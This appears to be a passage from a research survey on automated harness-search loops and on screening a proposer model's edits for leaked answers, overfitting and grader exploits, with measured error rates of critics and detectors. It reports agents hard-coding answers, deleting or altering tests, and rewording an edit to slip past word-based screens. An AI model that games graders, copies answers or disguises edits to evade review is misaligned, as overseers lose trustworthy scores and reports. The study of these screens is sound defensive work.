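The grader also needs checking before a search begins. In AlphaEvolve, a critique agent reviews the grader first, but some programs still received falsely high scores, for example by returning a value of an unexpected type. The critique agent has to predict how programs might exploit the grader, while the search can try thousands of programs and keep any that succeed.

It is useful to run the grader on known solutions as well as read it. On all 642 tasks in SWE-Bench Pro V2, the official patch passes and an empty patch fails. This check catches a grader that rejects a correct patch or accepts an empty one, but not one that accepts incomplete work. One of the original tasks asked for a new cache, a store of recently used data, and the tests covered only error cases. A read function that always reported failure and a write function that did nothing would both have passed. Dan and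 colleagues discarded 33 tasks because the tests were insufficient. Developers can also write a cheating program, like the fake interpreter, and check in advance whether the grader rewards it.

### What the proposer loses when answers are hidden

Hiding the failure records would make copying much harder, but it would also hide the faults that the proposer is supposed to fix. For example, an agent might write a date as "2026-03-05" when the test expects "05/03/2026". If the proposer learns only that the attempt failed, it may spend several rounds changing the wrong part of the harness. Seeing both dates lets it add an instruction to follow the date format given in the task, but it also lets it add the expected date itself, and either edit will make the test pass.

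Access to records appears to help the search in the available measurements. In Lee and colleagues' text-classification experiment, the search produced much better candidates with full records, although copied details could explain part of that gain on the search set.

Yu and colleagues tested harnesses on 60 held-out tasks, where copied answers would not help. The best harness from each of three generations evolved with execution feedback (compiler errors, failing tests and crash traces) produced working, secure code 50.0% to 58.3% of the time. The starting harness managed 43.3%, and a harness evolved without this feedback managed 35.0%. However, they say elsewhere that the 35.0% harness came from a method that rewrites the whole harness at once, so missing feedback may not be the only reason for its low score.

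A proposer also does not necessarily make good use of what it can read. In Evo-Bench, Kimi K2.7 Code opened raw records 52 times and DeepSeek V4 Pro four times, yet their best search scores were almost the same (45.9 and 46.5). Each model was run only once, so this is weak evidence about the value of the records in general.

The small model in He's study illustrates the other side of the trade-off, since it saw a failed question with its answer and then improved much more on that question than on others. None of these experiments varied only the proposer's access to expected answers and measured both copying and held-out gain, so it is unclear how much useful diagnosis a loop would lose if it hid the answers but left the rest of the record visible.

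A developer could give the proposer a description of the error, such as "wrong date format", without the expected date. But a model would usually have to write that description, and it would need to see the answer to do so. It might include the answer by mistake, or give enough detail for the proposer to work it out.

Another option is to divide the search tasks into two groups, much as Thresholdout separates its training set from its holdout. The proposer could read everything about one group, while the loop used the other to decide which candidates to keep. An answer copied from the first group would give a candidate no advantage in selection. Comparisons between candidates would be noisier, however, because they would use fewer tasks. If the standard error is 2 points on all 89 Terminal-Bench tasks, it rises to about 2.8 points on 44 similar ones.

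### Answers that isolation lets through

In the earlier example, a proposer found the password "marsh88" in an old record and wrote it into the system prompt. Evo-Bench's sandbox would keep the agent from opening that record, but the password would still be in the prompt, because the framework copies the whole harness, including the prompt, into the sandbox. Short answers to all 160 search tasks would fit in a small file and could get in the same way. Huang and colleagues scan the harness's code and tell the proposer not to transfer protected information, but the file permissions allow the edit. Their 448 held-out tasks would keep the copied answers from raising the final score, though the answers could still misdirect the search.

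File permissions have the same limitation in the other systems. The Darwin Gödel Machine agents that assumed a particular kind of memory error did so in code they were allowed to change. Harmony Harness had its containers and file restoration switched on when the variant whose proposer read the grader's raw error output got a false 100% security score. In SWE-Bench Pro V2, a clean container removes forged files left in the old sandbox, but a forgery inside the submitted patch enters the new container with the rest of the patch. Dan and colleagues therefore also audit the records of the attempts.

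Isolation also doesn't remove answers that a model memorised during training. Without access to GitHub, the model that had copied 351 solutions still solved 237 of those tasks. It may have worked out the repairs or remembered some of them, and closing the network doesn't show which. If a proposer writes a remembered solution into the harness, the solution at least appears in the diff, where a reviewer might recognise it.

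## Screening proposed edits

Advice written for one task usually raises that task's score more than general advice does, so a loop that selects edits by score alone will tend to prefer it. *PRECEPT* (Guo, Patir et al., 2026) measured the difference in coding agents that keep writing the same kinds of security flaw. Without advice, the three agents wrote working but vulnerable code in 27.5% of attempts. A principle worded for the relevant class of code lowered that to 16.7%. Advice written for the task itself lowered it to 6.9%, but it doesn't carry over to other tasks.

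A screen can reject the task-specific version based on its content, regardless of its score. Some screens apply fixed rules to the text of an edit, and others rely on a critic's judgment.

### Forbidden changes in program repair

GenProg often deleted whatever code made a test fail, which led to an early screen of the first kind. *Anti-patterns in Search-Based Program Repair* (Tan, Yoshida et al., 2016) lists seven types of change that a repair tool may not make, because they tend to produce patches that pass the tests without fixing the bug. For example, the tool may not delete a control statement such as an `if`, insert an early return that skips the rest of a block, or add a condition that is always true.

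The rules don't depend on the program under repair or its tests, so the researchers could add them to two existing tools, GenProg and the later SPR. The resulting patches pointed to the right line or function more often and removed less functionality. The tools also found most patches faster, presumably because they no longer spent time testing forbidden changes.

Sometimes the correct fix is a deletion, and these rules may prevent a tool from making it. The rules also cover only bad changes that someone has already noticed in earlier patches. For example, a patch that changes a constant to suit one test input breaks none of the three rules above.

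### Word lists, permitted files and size limits

Veritas, the harness for writing verifiers, has a screen that looks for benchmark content. Zhang and colleagues call it a mechanical lint, meaning a script that checks text for forbidden patterns without using a model. It rejects an edit if any of the following holds:

- an added line names a task, a benchmark or a domain
- an added line contains vocabulary from a reference solution
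- the edit changes a file outside a list of permitted instruction files and run settings
- the edit adds a numeric constant without stating a reason for it
- the edit is longer than a fixed limit

Each round tested a single edit, and the lint ran before any evaluation. If the lint rejected the edit, the round ended without an evaluation and the harness stayed unchanged.

The rule about constants is meant to catch tuned numbers, which can fit a search set closely without naming anything in it. A script can check that a reason is given, but not whether it is true. "Seven retries cover most slow servers" satisfies the rule even if the proposer chose seven because it gave the highest search score.

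The lint had less to catch than it would in most harness searches. When a model proposed the edits, it worked from aggregate failure counts, which contain few details to copy. A proposer that reads full execution records has far more chances to copy a file name or an expected value.

An edit can also be specific to a benchmark without containing a forbidden word. Veritas adopted two edits that each applied to a single benchmark. Both had passed the lint, so neither named its benchmark. The loop restricted them by switching each one on only for its own benchmark.

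Fixed rules can also reject useful edits. In the engineering run that Xia and colleagues describe, RRSI accepted a hint that helps the agent recover from a recurring tool error, "workdir must be an existing directory". Passes rose from 122 to 128 of 244, and token use rose by only 1.6%. The proposer found the error message in the failure records, but the message comes from the tool and could appear in any task. A rule against all text that occurs in the records would probably have blocked the hint.

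### Rewriting a lesson for a class of code

In PRECEPT, the content check is part of drafting. The system maintains a library of secure-coding principles that a coding agent consults while it works. The library starts from published guidelines, and the system revises it after the agent's failures. Guo and colleagues have the drafting model fill in three fields for each revised principle: the situation in which it applies, the check that must hold there, and the behaviour that must remain allowed. One principle covers redirects, where a program sends the user's browser to another address. It applies to any program that takes the target address from the request, without naming a specific program.

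Before a revision can enter the candidate library, its text must be complete and match the intended change. It must not contradict the rest of the library or weaken the published source. Any principle that reuses names or details from a training task must be rewritten. Guo and colleagues say this check removes the most common cause of drafted principles that fit only one task.

The drafting step was instructed to leave out such details, but the instruction alone was not enough. The coding agents also included them in notes for their own later use. Of the 28 notes they wrote after fixing a security flaw, 13 tied the lesson to the functions or fields of the task they had just finished.

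A strict check can end the search early. If no drafted revision in a step passes the checks, the step has no candidate, and PRECEPT stops after three such steps in a row.

Requiring each principle to state what behaviour it allows also helps a reviewer, because a rule that suits only one task is then harder to defend. But Guo and colleagues warn that text planted in a test's input could lead the drafting model to use this statement to add a narrow exception to a useful principle. The exception need not contain a task name, and no test would exercise it. The researchers suggest accepting an allowed behaviour only if it cites a functional test that failed without it.

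The ban on task details works less well when the useful knowledge is specific to a task or project. On SeCodePLT, a benchmark of single-function tasks, 70% of the security findings concerned only one task. On SusVibes, whose tasks come from real software projects, the figure was 98%. About half of the 30 SusVibes test tasks required knowledge of how the project enforces security, such as the permission rules in the Wagtail content-management system. A principle that mentions those rules is useful only for work on Wagtail. The researchers plan to write principles whose situation includes the project's name, much as Yu and colleagues keep a separate folder for each benchmark.

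### What the critics look for

RRSI's critic reads each diff before the loop scores the candidate. According to Xia and colleagues, it rejects edits that contain task names, entity names (such as a company in one task's documents), task-specific values, answers or any other logic specific to the search benchmark. An edit may change any component of the harness, and general improvements to a prompt or tool description can pass.

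The critic also rejects *inert machinery*, meaning additions that do nothing. These can't raise the true score, but they could receive the credit that RRSI's acceptance rule gives for changing a new kind of component. For example, a new skill file that the agent never opens would receive this credit and add almost no tokens. If its score stayed above the floor, the loop could accept the file even though it improved nothing.

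Other cases require judgment. RRSI's final legal harness includes a program that looks for arithmetic shorthand the agent left unexpanded. Failures on legal tasks prompted this check, but an accountant's report can have the same defect. The compulsory grid in Meta-Harness's legal harness also names no task, but it follows the grader's rubric. The critic's last category, "other benchmark-specific logic", seems broad enough to cover the grid, but the paper doesn't report testing the critic on it.

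*HarnessEvolve* (Jiang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) applies a narrower check to proposed edits. Its proposer works with records that make leaks likely. Before the search, the system runs the agent on every training task with both the question and the correct answer to get a *reference trajectory*, a record of a successful attempt. The proposer compares a failed attempt with this record to find the first step that went wrong. An evaluator discards reference attempts that merely restate the answer, but the proposer still sees how to reach the correct result.

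After each update, a model gives every edited file a leakage score from 0 to 1, according to whether the edits embed failed questions and their correct answers. The gate also counts the new worked examples in each file. If $\Delta$ is the set of edited files, $\ell(f)$ the leakage score of file $f$ and $n(f)$ its number of new examples, the update passes only if

$$\ell(f)\le 0.8\quad\text{and}\quad n(f)\le 5\qquad\text{for every } f\in\Delta.$$

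One bad file is enough to reject the whole update. Jiang and colleagues do not explain how they chose the 0.8 cutoff, and a file that the model scores at 0.7, which is fairly suspicious, would pass. The limit on examples applies to each file separately, so eight files of five examples each could hold one example for every task in a 40-task training batch, and only the leakage score could then cause the update to be rejected.

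When the gate rejects an update, the proposer gets an explanation and may revise the update up to three times. If the last revision fails too, the system drops the update and moves on to the next batch. These failures don't count toward the ten consecutive rejections that end a pass through the training tasks.

*HarnessCompass* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) allows only task-agnostic changes. In principle, this rule excludes rubric text and tuned constants as well as names and answers. A person or model still has to decide which changes qualify.

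After scoring, Vesper has a separate agent session read the candidate's code and decide whether it solves the problem or exploits the evaluator. Ishibashi and colleagues bar flagged programs from becoming parents, and they list hard-coded expected outputs among the exploits. But it can be unclear what counts as cheating. In circle packing, a program that prints stored positions for 26 circles may produce a valid packing. Whether that is a solution or a hack depends on whether the user wanted a packing or a method for finding one.

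None of the papers on RRSI, HarnessEvolve and Vesper prints the critic's prompt, so the categories and thresholds above are not enough to reproduce the screens. Two prompts with the same categories could lead a critic to judge a tuned default quite differently. Xia and colleagues do publish their critic's decisions and the exact diffs for each round, so an outsider can at least check individual decisions.

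### The diff and the proposer's explanation

A proposal usually consists of a code change and an explanation of why it should help. The explanation can name tasks for good reasons. Lin and colleagues, for example, require each edit to come with a prediction that names tasks. Searching the whole proposal for task names would reject every such edit.

RRSI's critic judges only what would enter the harness. In round 19 of the coding run, it noted that the predicted task names appeared in the rationale but not in the code, and it passed the candidate. Xia and colleagues argue that screening the diff keeps a well-argued edit from carrying details of the search tasks into the harness. The proposer can also easily make its explanation persuasive. For example, "This date filter prevents a common accounting error" sounds general, and a critic that reads it first may be less likely to check where the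 dates came from.

In the published pseudocode, the critic reads the diff and not the proposal, but its verdicts suggest that it also received some of the proposal. It reported that names appeared only in the rationale, which required information about the rationale. Its one outright rejection compared the component the proposer had declared with the one the diff changed, so it must also have received the declaration. The critic apparently based its verdict on the code but had access to other parts of the proposal, which protects less against persuasion than withholding the explanation would.

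Comparing each edit with its declared component also keeps RRSI's edit history accurate. If an edit to the system prompt were labeled "memory", the memory component would get the credit or blame for its effect.

There is also a case for letting the critic read the explanation, because it can reveal that an edit was fitted to the search tasks. A diff that adds the password "marsh88" to a prompt looks suspicious, but one that sets a time limit to 340 seconds does not. If the explanation mentions that one search task needs 331 seconds, the critic can tell where the limit came from. A screen could get the benefit of both approaches by having the critic judge the diff first and then read the explanation only for reasons to reject the edit. Access to the search tasks would also help, since the critic could look for the value there. HarnessEvolve's gate compares edits with the failed training tasks,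 which makes a copied question much easier to find.

A diff shows only one step of the search. Suppose an edit in round 5 makes the agent consult a table of default settings, and an edit in round 9 adds three rows to that table. The first edit contains no task content, and the second may look like routine maintenance. A critic that reads the whole program, as Vesper's does, is more likely to see what the two edits do together, but it has to read much more text.

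Some content never appears in a diff. A candidate might tell the agent to save useful findings in a notes file, which is sensible general advice. If the notes persist between attempts, the agent can fill them with answers during scoring, after the screen has approved the candidate. Dealing with this requires either fresh workspaces, which Huang and colleagues use, or an inspection of the files the agent leaves behind.

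### One edit through every screen

An invented example shows how much the screens differ. A search task asks for the total of the invoices in `ledger_q3.csv`. The file also includes some October rows, and the expected total covers only July to September. The agent adds up everything and fails. The proposer reads the record and writes this change:

```diff
+ if "ledger_q3.csv" in task_text:
+     prompt += "Use only rows dated 2025-07-01 to 2025-09-30."
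```

Now suppose the proposer rewords the edit so that it names no file and contains no digits:

```diff
+ prompt += "If a table has dates, use only rows from July to September."
```

The table gives the likely results, based on the published descriptions of the rules. Nobody has run these edits through the actual systems.

| Screen | Edit with the file name | Reworded edit |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-patterns | Passes, because it only adds a specific condition and some text | Passes |
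| Veritas | Rejected for changing program code, and for the dates unless it gives a reason for them | Probably passes if it is in a permitted instruction file |
| PRECEPT | Sent back, because the file name and dates come from a training task | Sent back only if the check recognizes the period in different words |
| RRSI | Rejected for a task-specific name and values | Depends on whether the critic sees the months as task-specific |
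| HarnessEvolve | May pass, because it contains neither the full question nor the answer | Probably passes |
| HarnessCompass | Rejected, because it applies to one task | Depends on how the system judges the general wording |
| Vesper | Probably passes, because it does not exploit the grader | Probably passes |

HarnessEvolve and Vesper may let even the first version through because neither checks for this kind of edit. The edit supplies one decision that the agent should have made itself, although it doesn't store the invoice total and the agent still has to add up the right rows.

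The reworded edit is arguably worse for users. The first version affected one file, whereas the second is an instruction to ignore three quarters of every year in any table with dates. This breadth makes the edit easier for the loop to catch through ordinary scoring. If another search task needs figures from March, the agent will fail it, which cancels the gain on the invoice task. But if the ledger is the only dated table in the search set, the edit keeps its full gain, and a rule that searches for suspicious words has no obvious one to match.

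A more carefully disguised edit could keep the narrow trigger by testing whether a table has columns called `inv_no` and `cost_centre`, which might be true of only one file in the search set. Yu and colleagues' planted edits include one of this type, triggered by a combination of file extension and crash type. A lint would need a list of the column names used in the tasks to catch such an edit. A critic might flag it because an instruction about dates has no obvious reason to depend on a column for cost centres.

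A good repair for the same failure would tell the agent to find the reporting period in the task or the file and use only the rows within it. This instruction fixes the invoice task and would also work on a report for March. It contains no value from the search task because the agent looks up the period while working. A critic can therefore usefully apply Yu and colleagues' question to any specific value in a diff and ask whether the agent could discover it while working.

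### A separate critic with the same model

Jiang and colleagues run their gate as an isolated judge, which they say prevents self-serving evaluation. A separate session does remove some sources of bias. The critic hasn't been searching for a way to make one task pass, and it isn't judging its own draft. If the system withholds the proposer's conversation, that conversation can't influence the critic either.

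However, a new session doesn't give the critic different knowledge or habits. RRSI uses Claude Opus 4.8 as the agent, the analyst that summarizes failures, the proposer and the critic. A second instance of the same model should easily recognize an answer that the proposer deliberately copied, but unintentional mistakes are harder to catch. If the model treats July to September as a sensible default when it writes the edit, it may well do so again when it reviews the edit. The critic would then be less likely to catch the mistake than its average performance suggests.

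Guo and colleagues had a good reason to use one model throughout. They wanted to know whether an agent could learn from its own failures, and a stronger reviewer might have supplied knowledge the agent lacked. The reviewing instances can reject a revision that meets the numerical acceptance criterion, but they cannot accept one that fails it, because ordinary code applies the criterion.

This restriction protects against a reviewer overrating a useless principle. It helps less against a principle fitted to one task, because the criterion uses results on the training tasks, where such a principle does well. However, the system requires that a gain on the targeted tasks come without a clear loss elsewhere. It also chooses between the final libraries using validation tasks from other families, which gives it another chance to drop a version that has become too specific.

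Vesper always uses GPT-5.1-codex-mini as its detector, which is a different and cheaper model than the proposer when GPT-5.2-codex writes the programs. In the other condition, GPT-5.1-codex-mini both writes and reviews the programs, and it flagged none of them. It probably wrote few crude exploits or none, because Ishibashi and colleagues also recorded no impossible scores from it in the runs without a detector. The comparison can't show whether the detector is more lenient toward programs written by the same model, because the two proposers also differ in ability.

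A cheaper critic might also fail to understand a subtle exploit by a stronger proposer. The direct way to measure how much the choice of model matters is to give the same edits to critics built on different models, which neither Xia and colleagues nor Ishibashi and colleagues did. A lint can supplement the critic and takes almost no compute. Its verdict is the same every time and doesn't depend on arguments in comments or on judgments about which defaults are sensible. But it can only catch the patterns it was written to match, which is a good reason to keep the critic as well.

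### Sending the reason back

HarnessEvolve and PRECEPT return a rejected edit for rewriting. RRSI drops it without recording it in the edit history, and Veritas ends the round. This choice affects both how many good ideas survive and how easily the proposer can get around the screen.

Many rejected edits contain something useful. In the ledger example, the proposer correctly identified that the agent ignored the reporting period. If the critic reports that the dates are specific to one task, the proposer can replace them with an instruction to look up the period. Without a reason for the rejection, the proposer may stop trying to fix a real fault or submit nearly the same edit again.

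But the same message also shows the proposer which words to remove. The smallest change that addresses "the edit names `ledger_q3.csv`" is the reworded version, which drops the name but still contains the answer to one task's question about dates. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because the proposer is instructed to satisfy the gate and has a failed task to fix, and the rewording does both.

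Allowing revisions also gives a fallible critic more chances to miss a leak. HarnessEvolve allows up to four drafts, the original and three revisions. If its critic caught 90% of leaking drafts and its errors were independent, as assumed earlier for RRSI's critic, at least one of four leaking drafts would get through in 34% of cases. But each new draft responds to the last objection, so later leaks may be harder to catch, unless the proposer responds by removing the leak.

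In Jiang and colleagues' pseudocode, the gate receives the edited files and the two thresholds but no earlier draft. The ledger edit would be much easier for a critic to assess if it saw both drafts. The second draft's rule about summer months looks strange on its own, but comparing it with the first draft clearly shows that it is the same date range with the file name removed.

When a screen rejects an edit, it could return only a category of reason, such as "contains a value that applies to one task", and require the next draft to say how the agent will obtain that value while working. This would give the proposer enough information to write a general repair without revealing the exact string that triggered the rejection. The critic could also check whether the new code contains the lookup.

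## Testing whether a screen works

A screen can pass a leak or reject an honest candidate, and how much each error matters depends on how common leaks are. Suppose a search has 40 candidates, two of which contain a leaked answer. If the screen catches 80% of leaks and wrongly rejects 10% of honest candidates, it stops 1.6 leaks on average and discards 3.8 honest candidates, so about 70% of its rejections are mistakes. The chance that at least one of the two leaks gets through is $1-0.8^2$, or 36%.

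Losing honest candidates to false alarms matters less than it seems. In the legal run of Xia and colleagues, the loop accepted four edits from 32 scored candidates, so it would have rejected most honest candidates anyway. At that rate, losing 3.8 candidates means losing about half an accepted edit. A leak raises the score, so the loop will probably accept any leak that the screen misses. A strict screen is therefore worth its false alarms, unless it wrongly rejects mostly the best edits.

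All of this depends on the two error rates, which Xia and colleagues do not report for RRSI's critic. Measuring them requires knowing which edits are bad.

### Planted edits

The simplest way to test a screen is to write the bad edits oneself. Wang and colleagues did this on a large scale, in the study that also audited the public records of five systems. They took recorded changes from HyperAgents, the Darwin Gödel Machine and AFlow, and had GPT-5.6 Sol, a more expensive relative of Luna, write one to five pairs of edits for each change. Each pair has a tampered edit and a harmless one, for the same place in the code and with the same apparent purpose. For instance, both might add code that retries a failed task, but the harmless edit records every attempt and the tampered one records only the successes. Since Sol wrote both, an auditor can't score well just by recognising Sol's style.

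The corpus supports two tasks. In *classification*, the auditor receives the whole change, the original files and the line numbers of one segment, and decides whether that segment is tampering. In *localization*, it gets no line numbers and has to list the tampered lines. Localization is closer to a critic's job, because nobody tells a critic where to look. The evaluation sets contain 1,765 and 1,801 samples, respectively.

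| Auditor | Segments classified correctly | Bad edits located | Harmless counterparts flagged | Cost of localization run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 49.6% | 7.6% | 8.5% | none |
| fastText (trained on word content) | 56.2% | 31.3% | 9.5% | not given |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 56.0% | 24.8% | 0.2% | $15 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 53.7% | 48.2% | 35.2% | $4 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, fine-tuned | 53.5% | 83.4% | 81.2% | $4 |
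| Claude Sonnet 5 | 80.0% | 58.7% | 7.4% | $69 |
| Grok 4.6 | 83.6% | 59.8% | 3.2% | $120 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 89.6% | 74.9% | 6.3% | $8 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 89.1% | 79.0% | 6.2% | $93 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 84.2% | 9.4% | $169 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.6% | 86.7% | 9.3% | $244 |

The classification scores make the auditors look better than they would be as critics. Claude Sonnet 5 judges 80% of segments correctly when it knows where to look, but misses four in ten bad edits when it doesn't. With Luna's localization rates, the search with two leaks would lose 2.4 honest candidates on average, and at least one leak would get through 44% of the time. With Sol's rates, the figures would be 3.5 candidates and 25%. (This assumes one edit per candidate. With more edits, false alarms would be more frequent.)

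The fine-tuned Qwen model shows why both error rates need to be measured. It finds almost as many bad edits as Claude Opus 5, but it would reject 31 of the 38 honest candidates. Fine-tuning raised its F1 score in classification from 43.8 to 69.6. F1 combines the share of bad segments an auditor finds with the share of its flags that are right, and an auditor that flagged every segment in a balanced set would score about 67.

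FastText, a small classifier that relies on the words in a text, did little better than guessing at classification. Wang and colleagues conclude that vocabulary is not a reliable sign of tampering. However, the pairs were a hard test for FastText, because both edits in a pair tend to use similar words. The result also doesn't count against a lint that searches for task names, which is a narrower check.

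For a search loop, the main limitation of the corpus is that it covers tampering rather than overfitting. Reading a protected answer file would violate one of the seven obligations that define tampering. But the earlier ledger example's instruction to use only rows from July to September violates none of them, and neither does a time limit tuned to one search task. An auditor could therefore find every planted edit in the corpus and still approve both.

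Sol also wrote the test that it did best on. But Claude Opus 5, from a different developer, found almost as many bad edits, so any advantage from sharing a developer with the test's author is probably small.

The eleven bad edits that Yu and colleagues wrote for Harmony Harness are the right kind for testing a screen, but there are too few to measure its miss rate precisely. Even if a screen caught all of them, its true miss rate could be as high as 24% (the one-sided 95% limit). Lowering that limit to 5% would take 59 planted edits with no misses. A developer could generate that many by using the pairing method on task-specific logic. The ledger example already provides one pair, with July to September written into the bad edit and an instruction to look up the reporting period in the good one.

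### Comparison with human review

Planted edits may be more blatant than the ones a proposer writes unprompted, so the alternative is to let models work normally and have people judge what they did. *EVILGENIE* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared three automatic detectors with human review in this way. It studied agents that cheat on programming problems, not proposers that edit a harness, but the detectors are of the same kinds.

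The researchers used 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems. Each agent worked in a folder where it could read and change everything: the problem statement, a solution file, test cases with expected outputs, and the script that ran the tests. The researchers withheld 30% of each problem's test cases, up to ten. They counted hard-coded answers and altered tests as *reward hacking*, which means raising the score without doing what the task intended. They counted partial solutions separately, such as a program that solves small inputs properly and prints 0 for all large ones.

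*Withheld tests* flag a solution that passes every visible test but fails a withheld one. Across three coding agents, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, this screen flagged 14 solutions. Seven were reward hacks, three were partial solutions, and four were legitimate programs that ran too slowly or failed on an unusual case. The researchers counted 14 hacks in all, so the screen missed half of them. Three of the missed hacks failed the visible tests because the agent had hard-coded only a few of the answers, and the other four passed both the visible and withheld tests.

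*File-edit detection* flagged six runs, all by Google's Gemini CLI. In one, the agent had edited the test script and removed its time limit, though its solution was correct. In the other five, it had deleted test files after passing. This detector can't catch an answer written into the solution file, where most of the cheating took place.

The third detector was a *model judge* that read the problem statement and the final code. With GPT-5 as the judge, it wrongly flagged three solutions as hacks and missed two hacks among 308 solutions by the OpenAI and Anthropic agents. Gabor and colleagues report a false-alarm rate of 1% and a miss rate of 16.7%, or two of 12 hacks. However, their error counts add up to 11 hacks, which would make the miss rate 18%.

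The paper calls the judge highly effective in unambiguous cases. Nine of the 154 problems were ambiguous, because the tests rejected some valid answers or contradicted the problem statement. On the rest, GPT-5 missed no hacks, and GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 made no errors of any kind. But only four hacks were on unambiguous problems, and a judge that catches four out of four could still miss about half of all such hacks.

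In both cases that GPT-5 missed, the agent had fitted its code to an incorrect test case. The judge couldn't see the tests, so the code probably looked like an honest mistake. A critic that reads a diff without the search tasks has the same problem when it sees an odd constant.

The human labels are also incomplete. The researchers reviewed 27 cases, mostly ones a detector had flagged, and spot-checked some of the others. They counted the rest as honest, including any hack every detector had missed, so the true miss rates could be higher.

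Judges seem to do worse on larger programs. Gabor and colleagues note that METR, which evaluates AI systems, found the same miss rate but a 4.6% false-alarm rate when it checked GPT-5's attempts at longer tasks. They also cite ImpossibleBench, a benchmark whose tests an agent can pass only by cheating. Judges did substantially worse there on SWE-bench repairs than on contest problems, and a harness diff that spans several files is more like a SWE-bench repair.

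These judges all date from 2025 or earlier. Wang and colleagues tested models from 2026, and the best two missed 13% to 16% of planted edits. That is close to GPT-5's miss rate on contest problems, but the newer models had to search much larger changes, and their test used planted edits instead of human verdicts on real behaviour. The similar numbers therefore don't mean judges have stopped improving.

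### Searches with and without the screen

A developer can find out whether a screen improves the final program with an *ablation*, which means running the search once with the screen and once without it, then comparing the two final programs on held-out tasks. Error rates don't measure this improvement. The search score is also the wrong measure, because a screen that works should lower it by removing false gains. An ablation takes into account the harm from discarding legitimate edits and the damage an early leak does to later rounds.

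A test of a screen can show a benefit only if the proposer produces something for the screen to catch. When Ishibashi and colleagues ran Vesper with and without its check, the cheaper model wrote no exploits that the check flagged, so that comparison measured only the drawbacks of checking. Their circle-packing problem also has no held-out tasks.

In an experiment on the legal benchmark, Xia and colleagues removed RRSI's safeguards in two groups. One group restricts what the proposer may write, for instance by limiting edits per candidate. The other contains the rules for accepting a candidate.

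| Version of the search | Search tasks | 40 held-out legal tasks | Average of three outside benchmarks | Tokens per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting harness, no search | 89.4 | 86.9 | 39.7 | 1.56 million |
| Neither group of safeguards | 92.8 | 88.9 | 40.3 | 3.80 million |
| Without the proposal group | 90.7 | 88.8 | 41.9 | 2.69 million |
| Without the acceptance group | 91.5 | 88.7 | 41.0 | 3.59 million |
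| Full RRSI | 90.5 | 89.2 | 43.6 | 2.42 million |

Together, the safeguards add 3.3 points on the outside benchmarks, but the table doesn't show how much of that comes from the critic. It is also unclear which partial version ran without the critic, because the paper's text describes it among the selection rules while the pseudocode runs it as the last step of the proposal stage. A test that removed only the critic would have measured its contribution.

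Luck in the search could also explain part of the differences. A second run of the full system reached 43.7 on the outside benchmarks, almost the same as the first, but Xia and colleagues report no second runs of the reduced versions. On the held-out legal tasks, all four searches finished within half a point of each other, so an ablation scored only on those tasks would have shown almost no benefit from any of the safeguards.

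HarnessEvolve's ablation isolates the screen better because Jiang and colleagues removed only the quality gate. Accuracy on the test questions fell from 86.9% to 80.1%, while the starting harness scored 43.4%. The gate contributed less than the other two parts they tested. Accuracy fell to 57.8% without the records of successful attempts and to 68.6% without the grouping of similar errors.

This is the most direct evidence here that a screen can improve results on unseen questions, but it is a single comparison of one model on one of the company's own datasets, about telecommunications networks. The results are single accuracies without intervals. The gate checks for excess worked examples as well as leaks, so cluttered prompts rather than leaks may have caused the loss of accuracy.

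Removing the gate also removes the revisions it triggers, and those revisions may improve the edits in other ways. A fuller experiment would switch the leakage check and the example limit on and off separately. It would also include a version that prompts the same number of revisions without mentioning leakage. If that version did as well as the full gate, the extra rewriting would explain the gain.

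### What a log of verdicts can show

The easiest evidence to get is the screen's own record. In the whole run, the RRSI critic rejected only one of the 38 coding candidates, for a mislabelled component, and none for leakage.

One explanation is that the proposer's instructions or training kept it from writing leaks. It can't have learned this from earlier rejections, because the edit history omits them. The other explanation is that the proposer did write leaks, but the critic, which runs on the same model, didn't recognise them.

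The log fits both explanations. The critic rejected none of the 38 candidates for leakage, so the share of candidates that leak and get caught is at most 7.6%, at the 95% level. Up to 9.5% of the candidates, or three or four of the 38, could have leaked if the critic catches 80% of leaks, and as many as 14 could have if it catches only 20%.

Planted edits would help show whether the critic's log is empty because the critic can't recognize leaks. A developer could slip 30 leaking edits into the critic's queue during a run, record the verdicts, and remove the edits before scoring. If the critic caught 27 of them, blindness would be an unlikely explanation, at least for leaks of that kind. If it caught five, the empty log would be very weak evidence that there were no leaks. Readers could also check the 37 published diffs that the critic passed against the search tasks to look for leaks it missed.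 Testing deterrence takes one more run, in which the proposer's instructions don't mention leaks or a critic. More leaks in that run would mean that the instructions had been preventing them.

A log from another system shows how misleading a high acceptance rate can be. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes a search that improves coding agents together with the model reviewers that judge their patches. The reviewers judge whether a patch is correct, not whether it leaks. Each patch also has a test result, so the researchers could check every verdict against it. They ran the search with GPT-6 Astra on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software-engineering tasks.

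One early reviewer accepted 221 of 230 patches (96%), a rate much like that of RRSI's critic. The accepted patches included all 26 that had failed their tests, but someone with only the log might have concluded that the patches were good.

The search replaced its reviewer several times, and only the last reviewer usefully separated good patches from bad ones. On 337 patches that both the last reviewer and an earlier one had judged, the earlier reviewers accepted 85% of failing patches and the last one accepted 19%. The 95% interval for this drop of 66 percentage points is 12 to 80 points, so the true improvement could be much smaller.

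The last reviewer was also much harsher on good work. It accepted 47% of the passing patches, compared with 89% for its predecessors. *Balanced accuracy* accounts for both changes by averaging the share of passing patches that a reviewer accepts and the share of failing ones that it rejects. It rose from 0.52 to 0.64, where 0.5 is what a coin toss would get:

$$\frac{0.89+0.15}{2}=0.52,\qquad \frac{0.47+0.81}{2}=0.64.$$

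The last reviewer judged 1,181 patches in total and accepted 35.0% of the passing ones and 20.8% of the failing ones, for a balanced accuracy of only 0.57. It had therefore mostly become stricter, and only modestly better at telling passing patches from failing ones.

Iacob and colleagues promoted reviewers according to their score on a separate set of patches with known verdicts. The second-to-last reviewer raised that score from 0.22 to 0.36 but still accepted 23 of the 25 failing patches it reviewed during the search. Only the last reviewer, which scored 0.48, did better during the search. A critic tuned on a corpus of planted edits could likewise score higher on that corpus without screening better in actual use, so its developers should also check it against labelled edits from the search in which they plan to use it.

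The more successful reviewers looked at more than the diff. Some read the project's code before deciding, and the last one applied the patch to a scratch copy of the project. Other things changed at the same time, so the extra access may not explain their success, but it would be easy to try giving that access to a critic that currently reads only the changed lines.

### Proposers that adapt to the screen

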